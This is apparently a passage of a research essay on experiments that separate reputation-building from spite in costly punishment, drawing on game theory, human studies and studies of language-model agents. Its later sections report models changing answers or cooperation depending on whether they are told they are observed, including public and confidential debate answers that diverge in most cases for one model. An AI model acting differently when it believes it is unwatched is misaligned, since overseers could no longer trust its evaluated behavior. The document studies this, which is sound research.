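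Suppose a responder in the $10 game meets five proposers in turn. Each proposer sees all the earlier encounters and can offer either $5 or $2. There is a 10 percent chance that the responder is tough and always refuses $2. Otherwise it is ordinary and cares only about money. A proposer who offers $5 is sure to keep $5. One who offers $2 keeps $8 if the responder accepts and nothing if it refuses, so the low offer earns more on average only if the chance of refusal is below 37.5 percent.

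An ordinary responder accepts $2 from the fifth and last proposer, so only a tough one would refuse. That proposer therefore offers $2 unless it thinks the responder is more than 37.5 percent likely to be tough.

An ordinary responder who gets a low offer from the fourth proposer could bluff by refusing it. If ordinary responders always bluffed, the last proposer would learn nothing from a refusal, its estimate that the responder is tough would stay at 10 percent, and the bluff would fail. Bluffing would be very profitable if they never did it, because a refusal would then prove toughness. In equilibrium they bluff about 19 percent of the time, and at that rate a refusal raises the estimate to 37.5 percent. The last proposer is then indifferent between its two offers and offers $5 two times in three, so the bluff gains an expected $2 and costs $2. The fourth proposer faces a 27 percent chance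 of refusal from tough and bluffing responders combined, so it offers $2.

Ordinary responders can bluff much more often against the third proposer, because a refusal at this point has to raise the estimate only to 14.1 percent, where the fourth proposer becomes indifferent. The total chance of a refusal is 71 percent, so the third proposer offers $5. Against the first two proposers, every responder would refuse $2.

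| Proposers left, counting this one | Offers $5 if the chance that the responder is tough exceeds | With a 10% chance at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | Offers $5; any responder would refuse $2 |
| 4 | 2.0% | Offers $5; any responder would refuse $2 |
| 3 | 5.3% | Offers $5; 71% chance of refusing $2 |
| 2 | 14.1% | Offers $2; 27% chance of refusal |
| 1 | 37.5% | Offers $2, unless a refusal has just raised the estimate |

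So three proposers in a row offer an even split, although nine responders in ten would take $2 in a single encounter. Each additional encounter multiplies the cutoff by 3/8, so even a tiny chance of toughness can be enough to produce even splits. If that chance is 1 percent and there are twenty proposers, the first sixteen offer $5.

In this setting, a tough responder is one that refuses $2 out of spite, inequity aversion, payback or commitment. A reputation-builder imitates a tough responder, and the imitation works because some responders really are tough. Early refusals are therefore almost useless for telling the motives apart. The two kinds of responder behave differently only as the last round approaches.

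### When opponents already know the type

Dilmé and Kolb's version of this model yields a second test. They add a public signal about the incumbent's type, which arrives at the end of every period and supplements whatever the incumbent's own actions reveal. An ordinary incumbent can still raise its reputation by fighting, but the signals keep lowering it, so each fight deters less.

How much less depends on how informative the news is. Dilmé and Kolb prove that a long horizon no longer deters all early entrants once the cost of fighting exceeds a certain maximum. For a very patient incumbent, that maximum approaches v(T − 1), where v is the value of keeping out one entrant and T is the expected number of periods before the news uses up the reputation created by a fight. If v is $3 and T is five periods, the maximum is $12, even in a game of a thousand periods. Without the news, patience and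 a long enough game would justify a fight at any cost. As the news comes to reveal the incumbent's type completely, play returns to Selten's result, in which everyone enters and the incumbent never fights.

The corresponding test for an AI agent is to reveal its type. The experimenter shows all five proposers that the responder's reward is only its own money, and tells the responder that they have seen this. A refusal can then no longer persuade anyone that the responder is tough, so a reputation-builder should take the $2 even in the first encounter. A spiteful responder with a σ above 1/4 should keep refusing. Hiding refusals from later proposers also removes the incentive to build a reputation, but revealing the type does so without hiding anything.

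The test needs more than a faint hint about the responder's type, because Dilmé and Kolb find that very noisy signals can even raise the value of a reputation slightly at some levels of belief. The ending also has to be known. Suppose another encounter always follows with probability δ, and proposers offer $5 until the responder accepts $2, and $2 forever after. An ordinary responder then has reason to refuse $2 whenever δ is at least 0.4, even though everyone knows its type, because refusing protects a record that still affects its future offers.

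### What people do in the chain-store game

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, varied the horizon in a chain-store game played by students at Princeton. Each defender met either four or eight entrants, and everyone knew the number in advance. A defender earned 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 if it acquiesced to an entry, and 70 if it fought. On average, a third of the defenders were "committed" types, with different payoffs that always made fighting the better choice. Entrants knew these odds but not which type they faced, and they saw how the defender had treated every previous entrant. The instructions referred to players only as first and second movers. Players went through the whole sequence four times in each session so that they could learn.

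Fighting here is costly punishment, since an uncommitted defender gives up 90 points to leave the entrant worse off than if it had stayed out. Fighting can also raise the defender's later earnings, because each entrant it deters is worth 140 points. The equilibrium model predicts that with eight entrants, uncommitted defenders would certainly fight any of the first three that entered, and all three stay out. After that, about 36 percent of entrants should enter if the defender has never backed down. The defender is willing to randomize between fighting and backing down only if giving up 90 points gains it the 140 about 64 percent of the time. With only four entrants, defenders should randomize from the start, and the same share of entrants should enter from the first period on.

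The number of entrants made almost no difference. In both the four-entrant and eight-entrant games, most uncommitted defenders acquiesced to the first entrant, fought more in the middle periods, and acquiesced to the last. The one significant difference in the first period was the opposite of what the model predicts: defenders fought less when they faced eight entrants than when they faced four. More than 80 percent of first entrants in the four-entrant game entered, and the rate was similar in the eight-entrant game, where the model predicts that none would.

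Defenders also kept fighting until the second-to-last period, whereas the model predicts that they back down more and more as the end approaches. *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) had tested an eight-period version with the same payoffs and found that half of the inexperienced weak defenders who had not yet backed down fought in the second-to-last period. Tingley and Walter describe their own results as more extreme. Jung and colleagues also found high levels of early fighting whether or not the experimenters had planted any strong types, so players seem to have the doubts about each other that the model requires even when the experimenters do nothing to create them.

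Tingley and Walter also ran a one-shot version with different students, in which uncommitted defenders chose to fight only 8 percent of the time, so at most a small minority fought because they liked fighting. Without this comparison, the horizon test would look like a failure. The sharp drop in fighting in the last period of the repeated game is also consistent with few defenders liking to fight, as is one student's explanation for backing down only then: "no one's going to see the results of your action." Fighting early also paid off, since defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that period but more in the later ones, in both versions of the repeated game.

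Some defenders departed from the model. Most defenders either regularly backed down or regularly fought. Nearly half never tried to build a reputation, and some explained that taking 160 points every time would earn the most, which is true for a single period but not for the whole game. Practice helped a little, as early fighting rose over the four repetitions, but even at the end about half of the uncommitted defenders in the eight-entrant game gave way to the first entrant. Late fighting hardly changed, perhaps because it is a mistake that loses fewer points and is harder to notice. Tingley and Walter also suggest that some defenders may have enjoyed being known as strong, or at least as not weak. Such a player wants the reputation for its own sake, and would be easy to mistake for one investing in later payoffs until there was no audience left.

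Four and eight entrants might produce the same early play for a simpler reason. By the investment rule, fighting the first of four entrants breaks even if it makes each of the other three 21 percentage points less likely to enter. With eight entrants, a drop of 9 points for each of the other seven is enough. A defender who expects fighting to have a moderate deterrent effect should therefore fight early in both games. To detect a reputation motive, a researcher should compare a horizon long enough to make fighting worthwhile with one that is too short. The surest choice for the short horizon is a game with no later entrants.

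### How language models respond to a shorter future

Most of the evidence on language models comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which models from OpenAI and Google played against each other and against classic fixed strategies. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player 0. Depending on the tournament, the match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, and the prompt included this probability. The table shows the results for the more advanced pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. "Forgave" means that the model cooperated again right after the other player had exploited it.

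| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | Gemini forgave | OpenAI cooperated | OpenAI forgave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 3.4% | 87.6% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 1.7% | 87.1% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 0% | 95.7% | 16.7% |

Gemini's behavior largely matched the theory of repeated games. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of the game ending after each round is 50 percent or less, so the big change in behavior should come between 25 and 75 percent, and it did. The OpenAI model cooperated more when further rounds were unlikely. Its last forgiveness figure is based on about six cases, but its cooperation rate covers 194 decisions.

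Each tournament ran only once, and its population evolved toward the more successful strategies. By the fourth phase of the 75 percent tournament, every surviving agent was either Gemini or a strategy that opens by defecting. These opponents can't explain Gemini's collapse, however, because in matches that short about three moves in four are opening moves, made before the agent has seen anything of its opponent.

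None of this shows how either model would treat a $2 offer, because defection in a prisoner's dilemma is not costly punishment. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. An agent that defects after a betrayal may therefore be retaliating, acting out of spite, or simply taking the higher payoff. Cooperating is what gives up points in this game, so a shorter future should make a reputation-builder harsher in the prisoner's dilemma but gentler in the ultimatum game, where harshness loses money. Gemini's declining forgiveness is a sign that its cooperation was instrumental, not that it was spiteful. The results bear on refusals only indirectly, by showing that one model could adjust to the remaining horizon how often it gave up points, and that another, given the same information, didn't.

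A model may also be reacting to the wording of the instructions. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) adapted an experiment with people to compare games of one, two or four rounds with games that continued with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which have the same expected lengths. A game that continues with probability 0 lasts one round, and people cooperated 9 percent of the time in it, against 10 percent when the instructions said there was one round. The six language models cooperated 33 percent of the time when the continuation probability was 0 and 16 percent when the instructions said there was one round. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 100 percent and 37.5 percent. Raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.75 increased human cooperation from 27 to 38 percent, but the models' average stayed at about 38 percent. On average, then, the models responded to the mention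 of possible future rounds but hardly at all to the expected number of rounds.

Some later models adjust better to a known ending. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including several 2026 releases that have since been superseded. In ten-round cooperation games with an announced ending, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 percent through round 9, then never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100 percent and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round.

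Affonso reads the Opus result as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, while granting that it may just not be inclined to reason backward about cooperation. The decline from 100 to 57 percent could be a partial response to the approaching end, but it could also come from Opus responding to its opponents' previous moves. Across the whole game, Opus cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection. If about 59 percent of its opponents cooperated in round 9, the same pattern would produce a 57 percent rate in round 10 even if Opus ignored the ending. Only the last round itself explains Gemini 3 Pro's fall to zero, because that model cooperated after 78 percent of its opponents' cooperative moves overall, and its opponents were fixed strategies, most of which could not anticipate the end.

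### Known, random and undisclosed endings

An agent's knowledge of when a game will end can affect its behavior more than the actual end point does. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolated this effect in a game in which two agents choose each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Every game could last up to ten periods. When the agents were told only that the number of periods was unknown, 65 percent of games ended in an attack, compared with all of them when the agents were told there were exactly ten. For Claude Sonnet, the share of games ending in an attack rose from zero to 100 percent.

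The attacks did not wait for period 10. Three quarters of the games with an announced ending were over in the first period, and only one reached the last before anyone attacked. Many agents worked backward from the final period, in their written reasoning, to the conclusion that they should attack at once. (Attacking, like defecting, is the better move in the current period whatever the other side does, so this isn't costly punishment either.)

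Testing for a drop in refusals in the last round assumes that an agent concerned with its reputation refuses low offers earlier. But an agent that follows Selten's reasoning to the end, and expects proposers to do the same, accepts $2 in every round of a game of known length. It would look like an agent with no concern for reputation, even though it has only concluded that it can't build one in that game. Running the same agent in a game with a random ending and a high chance of continuing would show which kind of agent it is.

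An undisclosed ending creates the opposite mistake. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected such a mistake in their own earlier release. Their models had played a 15-round repeated prisoner's dilemma and cooperated at rates of about 89 to 95 percent through the last round. The first release had judged this against the prediction for a game with a known last round, which is defection throughout. But the prompts had shown only the number of the current round, not the total, so the models had not been told that round 15 was the last, and cooperating was reasonable. The same audit found that a limit on answer length had made some models return empty replies, which the software silently replaced with fixed actions. An agent whose moves are replaced this way will appear indifferent to the horizon.

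### The closest thing to a direct test

A direct test would hold a provocation fixed, vary how much future the agent expects, and record whether it still gives up some of its own payoff to punish. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closest. Two agents repeatedly choose quantities in the standard model of two competing firms, where an agent that chooses x against a rival's y earns a profit of x(15 − x − y). The agents had settled into cooperation when, in round 6, the experimenters forced one of them to defect to 5.625. The other responded with 5.0, although the most profitable response was about 4.69. In the final round, an agent facing a rival at 4.5 chose 5.25, which was the most profitable response. The paper concludes that the agents discard their social preferences once there is no future cooperation to enforce.

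The punishment was small. Under the profit formula, choosing 5.0 instead of 4.69 reduced the agent's profit of 22 by about 0.1 and its rival's profit by about 1.8. This still counts as costly punishment, and because the rival lost about 18 times as much as the agent, any σ above 0.06 would be enough to motivate it. But 5.0 is also the quantity that both firms choose in the one-shot equilibrium of this game, so an agent that had stopped trusting its rival and returned to equilibrium play would have chosen it without any wish to punish. The final round also did not repeat the provocation, since a drift to 4.5 is a milder offense than a jump to 5.625. Forcing the same defection in round 6 and in the last round would have made a much better comparison.

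In the public goods games with fines in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), contributions commonly collapsed in the last round, and one Qwen agent explained that no opportunities remained for future cooperation or punishment. This collapse in contributions is little evidence about whether agents also stop fining each other when the end is near. Teo's experiment with Qwen 2.5 agents suggests why a reputation for fining might not be worth having in such groups. The option to punish raises people's final-round contributions by roughly twelve tokens, but it slightly lowered those of Teo's agents, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on model size. If potential free riders don't respond to the threat of fines, the return in the investment rule is zero however many rounds remain, and an agent that punished them anyway would need some other reason.

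### What a flat line or a late drop can mean

An agent that refuses $2 as often in the last encounter as in the first may be acting from spite, inequity aversion or commitment. But it may also want a reputation and be bad at building one, like the half of Tingley and Walter's defenders who never saw the point of fighting, or the ones who fought too long.

A control without an opponent can check whether the agent understands the horizon. In this control, the agent is offered an investment with the same numbers: it pays $2 now and receives 75 cents in each remaining round. An agent that makes this investment in the last round doesn't understand the horizon, so its last-round refusals are no evidence of spite. If an agent declines the investment in the last round but still refuses the $2 offer there, its refusal is much harder to attribute to a misunderstanding of the horizon.

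A drop in refusals near the end is better evidence for reputation-building, but it has other possible explanations. By the last round, the agent has a longer transcript to read and a longer history with its opponents. Comparing round 5 of a five-round game with round 5 of a ten-round game, after identical histories, separates the effect of rounds remaining from the effect of rounds played. The words "last round" may also lead the agent to repeat a lesson from game theory textbooks. Zheng and colleagues' pair of equivalent one-round games is a good check for this, because an agent that is calculating should treat "this is the only round" and "the chance of another round is zero" alike.

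Inequity aversion can also produce a late drop if the agent compares total earnings. A responder that has accepted $5 from each of five earlier proposers has $25 by the time a sixth offers it $2. It is already far ahead of this proposer, who plays once and can earn at most $8, so refusing would not reduce any disadvantage. The experimenter can remove this possibility by paying for only one randomly chosen encounter, so that earlier winnings don't accumulate.

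Refusals or fines might also increase at the end. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a Mixtral agent decided against an early fine because it might start a cycle of retaliation. A spiteful agent with the same worry would wait to punish its rivals until the last round, when they could no longer retaliate. Reputation-building predicts less punishment at the end, so if costly punishment rose in a known final round while the provocation stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against it.

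## Varying whether future opponents observe the act

A refusal can build a reputation only if later proposers learn of it. An experimenter can therefore make the same $2 offer, with the same payoffs and number of future encounters, and vary only whether later proposers learn the response. A pure reputation-builder refuses only if they will learn it. The formulas for spite, inequity aversion and negative reciprocity have no term for whether later proposers observe the response, so they predict the same choice either way.

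Suppose, as in the horizon test, that each proposer who hears of the refusal offers $5 instead of $2 with probability 0.25, and that four proposers are still to come. Refusing costs the agent $2. It brings an expected $3 if all four hear of it and nothing if it stays hidden. But the agent may not be sure that a hidden refusal will stay hidden. If it puts the probability of a leak at q, refusing brings an expected $3q, which exceeds $2 only if q is above 2/3. With twenty proposers to come, refusing brings $15q, and a q of 0.14 is enough. The test therefore works best with few proposers to come, because an agent with a lot to gain from its reputation will refuse even if it thinks a leak is unlikely.

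The experimenter can run this comparison in the very first encounter, on prompts that differ by one sentence, and the agent doesn't have to reason backward from a last round. The private condition takes some care to set up, though. The proposer who made the offer has to leave without talking to the others. Later proposers should know that the game keeps no records, since they might otherwise read a blank record as a sign that the responder has something to hide. (Showing the act under an alias is a different manipulation, because later proposers then see the act but can't tell whose it was.)

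### Who might be watching

The proposer in an ultimatum game always learns of a refusal, because it leaves them with nothing. If the two players never meet again, the responder can't profit from the proposer's opinion of them, but the refusal can still change the proposer's later offers to others. In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) ran ten rounds in which proposers met a different responder each time. Proposers who had just been refused raised their next offer by 7 percent of the sum being divided, which benefited a different responder. An agent that refuses in order to raise offers to others isn't building a reputation for itself.

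Reputation-building requires an audience of later partners, but the experimenter also observes the act. People may refuse a low offer partly because a researcher will see their choice. A language model's testers may also be its trainers. If training rewarded answers that graders found principled, whether the model refuses may depend on what a grader would think, even when no later proposer will learn of the refusal.

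Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, separated the proposer from the experimenter in a study of 427 students in Hefei, China. They used the impunity game, where a refusal costs the proposer nothing but still shows whether someone will give up money over an unfair offer. Each student took an envelope containing cash and an offer that supposedly came from an earlier participant, went into a cubicle, and either pocketed the money or left it. The student then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. In some sessions an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. The rules in the envelope told the student whether the proposer would learn of the decision. When the proposer kept 8 yuan and the student stood to get 2, the refusal rates were:

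| | Proposer would learn of it | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| No experimenter watching | 52.6% | 31.3% |

Either audience alone raised refusals above half, and adding the other made little difference. A researcher who sat in the cubicle throughout and hid the decision only from the proposer would have compared 59 percent with 58 percent and concluded that observation has no effect. Yamagishi's earlier impunity experiments had found no significant difference, and Ma and colleagues suspect that his participants felt the experimenters could trace their choices. Tests of AI agents could miss an effect for the same reason, since hiding refusals from later proposers may change nothing if the agent behaves as though its developer's opinion were at stake in both conditions.

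Nobody in this study could reward a student later for having refused, so refusing more often under observation can't have been a sound way to get better future offers. The higher rates may reflect a wish to look principled, or a habit of acting as if one's reputation were at stake. In private, 31 percent still refused, which Ma and colleagues attribute to negative emotions such as anger. That is plausible for many of these students, but some private refusals probably have another source. On a hypothetical questionnaire, 26 percent of students in the fully private condition said they would refuse 9 yuan when the proposer kept only 1, compared with 8 percent who would refuse an even split. Students can hardly have been angry at getting nine tenths of the money.

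### People with and without a record

Fehr and Fischbacher varied whether proposers could see what a responder had rejected in the past. Responders played ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, each against a new proposer, and stated the smallest amount they would accept. The average threshold was about 3 units when proposers couldn't see the responder's record and more than 4 when they could. Thresholds rose immediately when responders moved into the condition with records, and fell immediately when others moved out of it. Of 94 responders, 82 percent set a higher threshold when they could build a reputation, and the rest kept theirs roughly constant.

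Most people quickly respond to this manipulation as reputation-building predicts, but they also often refuse offers when there is no reputation to gain. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* interprets this as responders strategically exaggerating a real willingness to refuse, and adds that exaggerating is only worthwhile if some responders really are committed to refusing. Imitating a tough type works the same way in the chain-store model.

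A single $2 offer would have missed the effect in a typical responder. Someone whose threshold rises from $3 to $4 when observed would reject $2 in both conditions and seem indifferent to observation, but an offer of $3.50 would show the difference. An experimenter testing an AI agent should therefore ask for its threshold or try a range of offers.

This matters more with newer language models, because some give nearly the same answer every time. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had agents divide points between members of their own group and another group. After ten rounds of play, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It looked insensitive to what had happened in those rounds, but it responded strongly when Chen supplied a scripted history in which the groups had treated each other very differently. A model that accepts $2 every time, in public and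 in private, may likewise need a different offer or history before an observation effect can appear.

### GPT-4o agents that punish in public and in private

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) varied how visible costly punishment was. They adapted an experiment that the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues had run with people, using GPT-4o agents for every player. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024 and is now several generations out of date.

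In the first stage, a Helper with $10 could share money with a Recipient but, by design, always gave nothing. A third agent, the Signaller, saw this and could pay $2 to punish the Helper by taking away $6. In the second stage, a newcomer called the Chooser decided how much money to send the Signaller. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return. In the public condition, the Chooser knew whether the Signaller had punished, and the Signaller knew this in advance. In the private condition, the Chooser didn't know, and the Signaller's instructions promised that the decision would stay private. Signallers punished in 64.8 percent of public cases and 48.9 percent of private ones, a statistically significant difference (N = 400).

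Each agent was GPT-4o plus a set of extra prompts, called components, whose answers fed into its decision. Cross and colleagues added components until the agents reproduced what people had done. Agents without a persona (an assigned background and personality) always punished the Helper. With personas, some punished and some didn't, but Choosers still trusted both kinds equally. Choosers sent more to punishers only after another prompt asked them to consider what kind of person their partner was and how that partner might respond. The table shows the share of the available money that players sent and returned.

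| | People | Agents with persona and partner prompt | Agents with persona only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9% | 45.0% | 48.9% |

Punishers returned more than non-punishers in all three columns. The personas alone made punishment a true sign of trustworthiness, but Choosers didn't act on that sign without the partner prompt.

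Based on these figures, punishing lost money if the Chooser starts with $10, as the Helper did. A punisher receives about 90 cents more than a non-punisher, or $2.70 after tripling. A Signaller that returns 45 percent of the money keeps about $1.49 of that, less than the $2 fee. If Choosers had rewarded punishment as much as people did, the extra amount after tripling would have been about $4.90, and the same Signaller would have kept $2.70 of it, more than the fee. The agents couldn't know the return in advance, so some may have punished as an investment that turned out badly. Others may have been playing the part of someone who likes to be seen doing the right thing. The higher rate of punishment in public is consistent with both explanations.

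### What the 16-point gap measures

Cross and colleagues read the gap of 16 percentage points as the share of punishment motivated by reputation, and take the punishment that remained in private as evidence of a strong intrinsic motivation to enforce fairness norms. The first inference is sound, since the visibility of the act was varied, but it gives only a minimum. An agent with sufficient reasons of both kinds would also punish in private, and so would be counted as wholly intrinsically motivated. Reputation could therefore have been sufficient for as few as 16 percent of the Signallers or as many as 65 percent. To narrow that range, an experimenter would have to weaken the intrinsic reasons, for instance by having a lottery decide that the Helper gives nothing, and measure how much public punishment remains.

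The private rate is much harder to interpret because it depends on the personas. The same model without them punished every time. The persona prompt asked each agent how it approached "trust and fairness in economic decisions vs maximizing your own payoff", which comes close to asking whether it would pay to punish. The 48.9 percent therefore describes GPT-4o playing a particular set of personas. A more selfish set would presumably have punished less in private, which would have lowered the intrinsic share with no change to GPT-4o.

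Private punishment also need not come from a concern for fairness. The Signaller paid $2 to remove $6, so anyone with a spite parameter σ above 1/3 would do it. Because the Helper was always selfish, the experiment can't separate those who punish selfishness from those who would punish anyone. A Helper who shares generously would make a good control. An agent that fines this Helper in private is acting either from spite or because the prompt offers the option. The second explanation is plausible for language models, since Teo's Qwen 2.5 agents chose whom to fine erratically.

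Some Signallers may also have disbelieved the promise of privacy. Suppose a share d of them did, and punished at the public rate. The observed gap would then be 1 − d times the true gap. If 30 percent were doubters, the true gap would be 15.9/0.7, or about 23 percentage points, and the private punishment rate among those who believed the promise would be 42 percent instead of 49. This correction assumes that the doubters were otherwise like the other Signallers.

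### Observation in other games

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, made a similar comparison in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told some agents that their choice would go on record for future opponents to see and would update a public reputation score, and told others that their choice was anonymous and unrecorded. Observation raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in three small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and by 3.9 points in two instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B). The effect in the instruction-tuned models was also unstable and reversed at some opponent scores.

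The models responded far more to the opponent's reputation than to their own. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with highly rated opponents than with poorly rated ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more. An agent can evidently use a record to judge others without doing much to improve its own. People can respond more to the chance to build a reputation. In an experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher review, donors helped a stranger 37 percent of the time when they couldn't gain a reputation and 74 percent when they could.

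*SODE* measured cooperation, so it doesn't directly show whether these models would punish or refuse more when observed. Reputation-building could change refusals in either direction. A responder that wants to be known as tough would refuse $2 more often in public, while one that wants to be known as agreeable would refuse it less often. A model trained to be pleasant to its users might well refuse less, and a population containing both kinds could show no average difference. The experimenter should therefore compare each agent's observed and unobserved choices, and count a change in either direction as a sign that the audience matters.

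*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right manipulation but measures a different outcome. In its Hierarchical Game, five agents contribute to a common pot, and an elected manager can spend 1 token to take 3 from any of them. Under transparent punishment, everyone sees whom the manager punished and why. Under hidden punishment, only the target knows. Under anonymous punishment, the target sees a loss but not who caused it, although, as Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge, only the manager can punish, so the target could guess.

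Managers face a vote every five rounds, so a visible punishment can earn or lose them support. Comparing how much they spend on punishment under the transparent, hidden and anonymous rules would test whether they punish to influence voters. Seyedin and colleagues instead compare how often agents broke their promises to contribute. Grok 3's rate of broken promises rose from 0 percent under transparent punishment to 2.6 percent under hidden and 4.3 percent under anonymous punishment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 0, 0.6 and 2.0 percent, respectively. Qwen Plus stayed near 21 percent under both transparent and anonymous punishment. These differences are small, come from a handful of trials without variance estimates, and measure honesty rather than spending on punishment.

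Even the right measure might have shown little, because punishment can be very rare in such games. In a related experiment from the same paper, a manager built on one model supervised four workers built on another. The results list no punishments or rewards for any of the six pairings. Most workers were already contributing, so managers had few offenses to punish. Adding a scripted free rider that behaves identically in every condition would give them one.

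### A habit of acting as if observed

Concern for reputation may explain punishment even when it is anonymous. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, point out that in ordinary life someone usually is watching, that checking takes effort, and that a person who visibly checks looks calculating. It can therefore make sense to assume by default that one's reputation is at stake. On this account, people who punish anonymously do so without considering whether anyone is watching, rather than as a deliberate precaution against a hidden observer.

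Jordan and Rand derived a test from this idea. Sharing money with a stranger is a stronger sign of good character than punishing a selfish person, so someone who has had the chance to share gains less of a reputation by punishing. In anonymous experiments with a total of 6,076 participants, people punished more when they had no chance to share, even though neither act could affect their reputation. The effect was larger among people who tend not to deliberate, as one would expect if they were following a rule of thumb. When reputation was at stake, less deliberative people were no more sensitive to sharing opportunities than others.

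*Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) disputes the claim that people punish strangers because human psychology evolved in small groups and misfires in the laboratory. Fehr and Henrich argued that if this were so, people would behave much the same whether or not they will meet again, but they don't. In one public goods experiment with punishment, participants contributed 95 percent of their money when they stayed with the same group and only 60 to 70 percent in one-shot play. Many participants also punished in some experiments that hid individual choices from the experimenters.

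This is a good argument against the view that people can't tell the two situations apart. It is weaker against Jordan and Rand, whose account requires only that some people sometimes fail to check which situation they are in. The responders who raised their threshold from 3 to 4 had plainly noticed that they now had a record, but that doesn't explain why their threshold was already 3 without one. *Punitive but Discerning*, a more recent paper covering eight studies with 15,472 Americans, confirms that an audience matters to people. It concludes that reputation can motivate punishment even when it is unclear whether the target deserves it.

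A trained agent can acquire the same habit more simply. Suppose a reinforcement-learning responder has played only games in which later proposers saw everything. It learned to refuse $2 and had no reason to check whether a game was public. In its first private game, it will probably refuse again because refusing built its reputation in training, even though it isn't trying to build a reputation now. Further training can test how persistent the habit is. If private games are added and the reward is only money, each private refusal loses $2 and gains nothing, so the refusals should die out. If they persist, either the reward includes something besides money or the agent can't tell which games are private.

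Researchers can't usually retrain a large language model for an experiment, but they can borrow Jordan and Rand's method and vary how impressive a private refusal would be if anyone saw it. In one version, later proposers have already watched the responder turn down $3 in an earlier public game, so they would learn little from seeing it turn down $2 now. In the other version, they don't know about the earlier refusal. If private refusals are less common in the first version, the agent is following reputational cues even without an audience. An agent acting from spite would refuse equally often in both. A desire to be consistent with the earlier refusal would make private refusals more common in the first version, so finding fewer there would be even stronger evidence that the agent is following reputational cues.

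### Whether the agent believes it is unobserved

An agent can also refuse in private because it has considered the promise of privacy and doesn't believe it. The promise is often false. *SODE* told models in its private condition that their choices would not go on record, but the researchers had to record those choices to analyze them. A model that can recognize it is in an experiment has good reason to doubt such a promise. Ma and colleagues could solve this problem with a ballot box, but there is no equivalent for a language model's reply, because whoever sends the prompt can read it.

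Models can change their output when a prompt describes who is watching. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026), GPT-5.2 agents debated whether AI is conscious under different descriptions of the audience. Their vocabulary became 24 to 25 percent more varied over a debate when the prompt described monitoring and evaluation by people, and 22 percent more varied when it described an automated AI auditor. The increase was 18 percent when the prompt named researchers as the intended audience but denied that they were monitoring. These are modest differences in writing style, from 20 debates per condition. The agents were responding to what the prompt told them, so despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that a model can detect an undisclosed test. The results are still a reason to control for the experimenter as an audience when varying whether future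 opponents observe the act.

A promise of confidentiality can have a much larger effect. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) tested ten models in debates, including some where one side had something to lose by disagreeing openly, such as a junior researcher who depended on a senior colleague. At each turn the agent gave one answer in confidence and another in public. The two answers took opposite positions about 3 percent of the time in the baseline debates and roughly 40 percent when one side had something to lose. In those debates, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers diverged more than 90 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6's 9 percent.

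The promise of confidentiality almost certainly influenced Gemini, because its public and confidential answers differed so often. Opus's low figure has at least two explanations. Opus may take the same position whoever is listening, or it may treat the confidential channel as no more private than the public one. The same explanations could apply to an agent that punishes as often in private as in public. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution against treating the confidential answers as privileged access to what a model believes. Stating a position in these debates also cost the models nothing, whereas refusing an offer costs the responder money.

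An experimenter can use predictions to test whether the agent believes its choice is private. After the agent has chosen, the experimenter gives fresh copies of it the same transcript, ending in a refusal for some and an acceptance for others, and asks what the next proposer will offer. Using separate copies keeps the question from influencing the choice. The two groups' predictions should differ by about 75 cents in the public condition of the running example and be equal in the private condition. If they differ by 30 cents in the private condition, the agent is treating a leak as about 40 percent likely. With four proposers to come, a private refusal would then bring an expected $1.20, too little to justify giving up $2, so doubt about privacy can't explain the refusal. With ten to come, it would bring an expected $3, so doubt about privacy could explain it.

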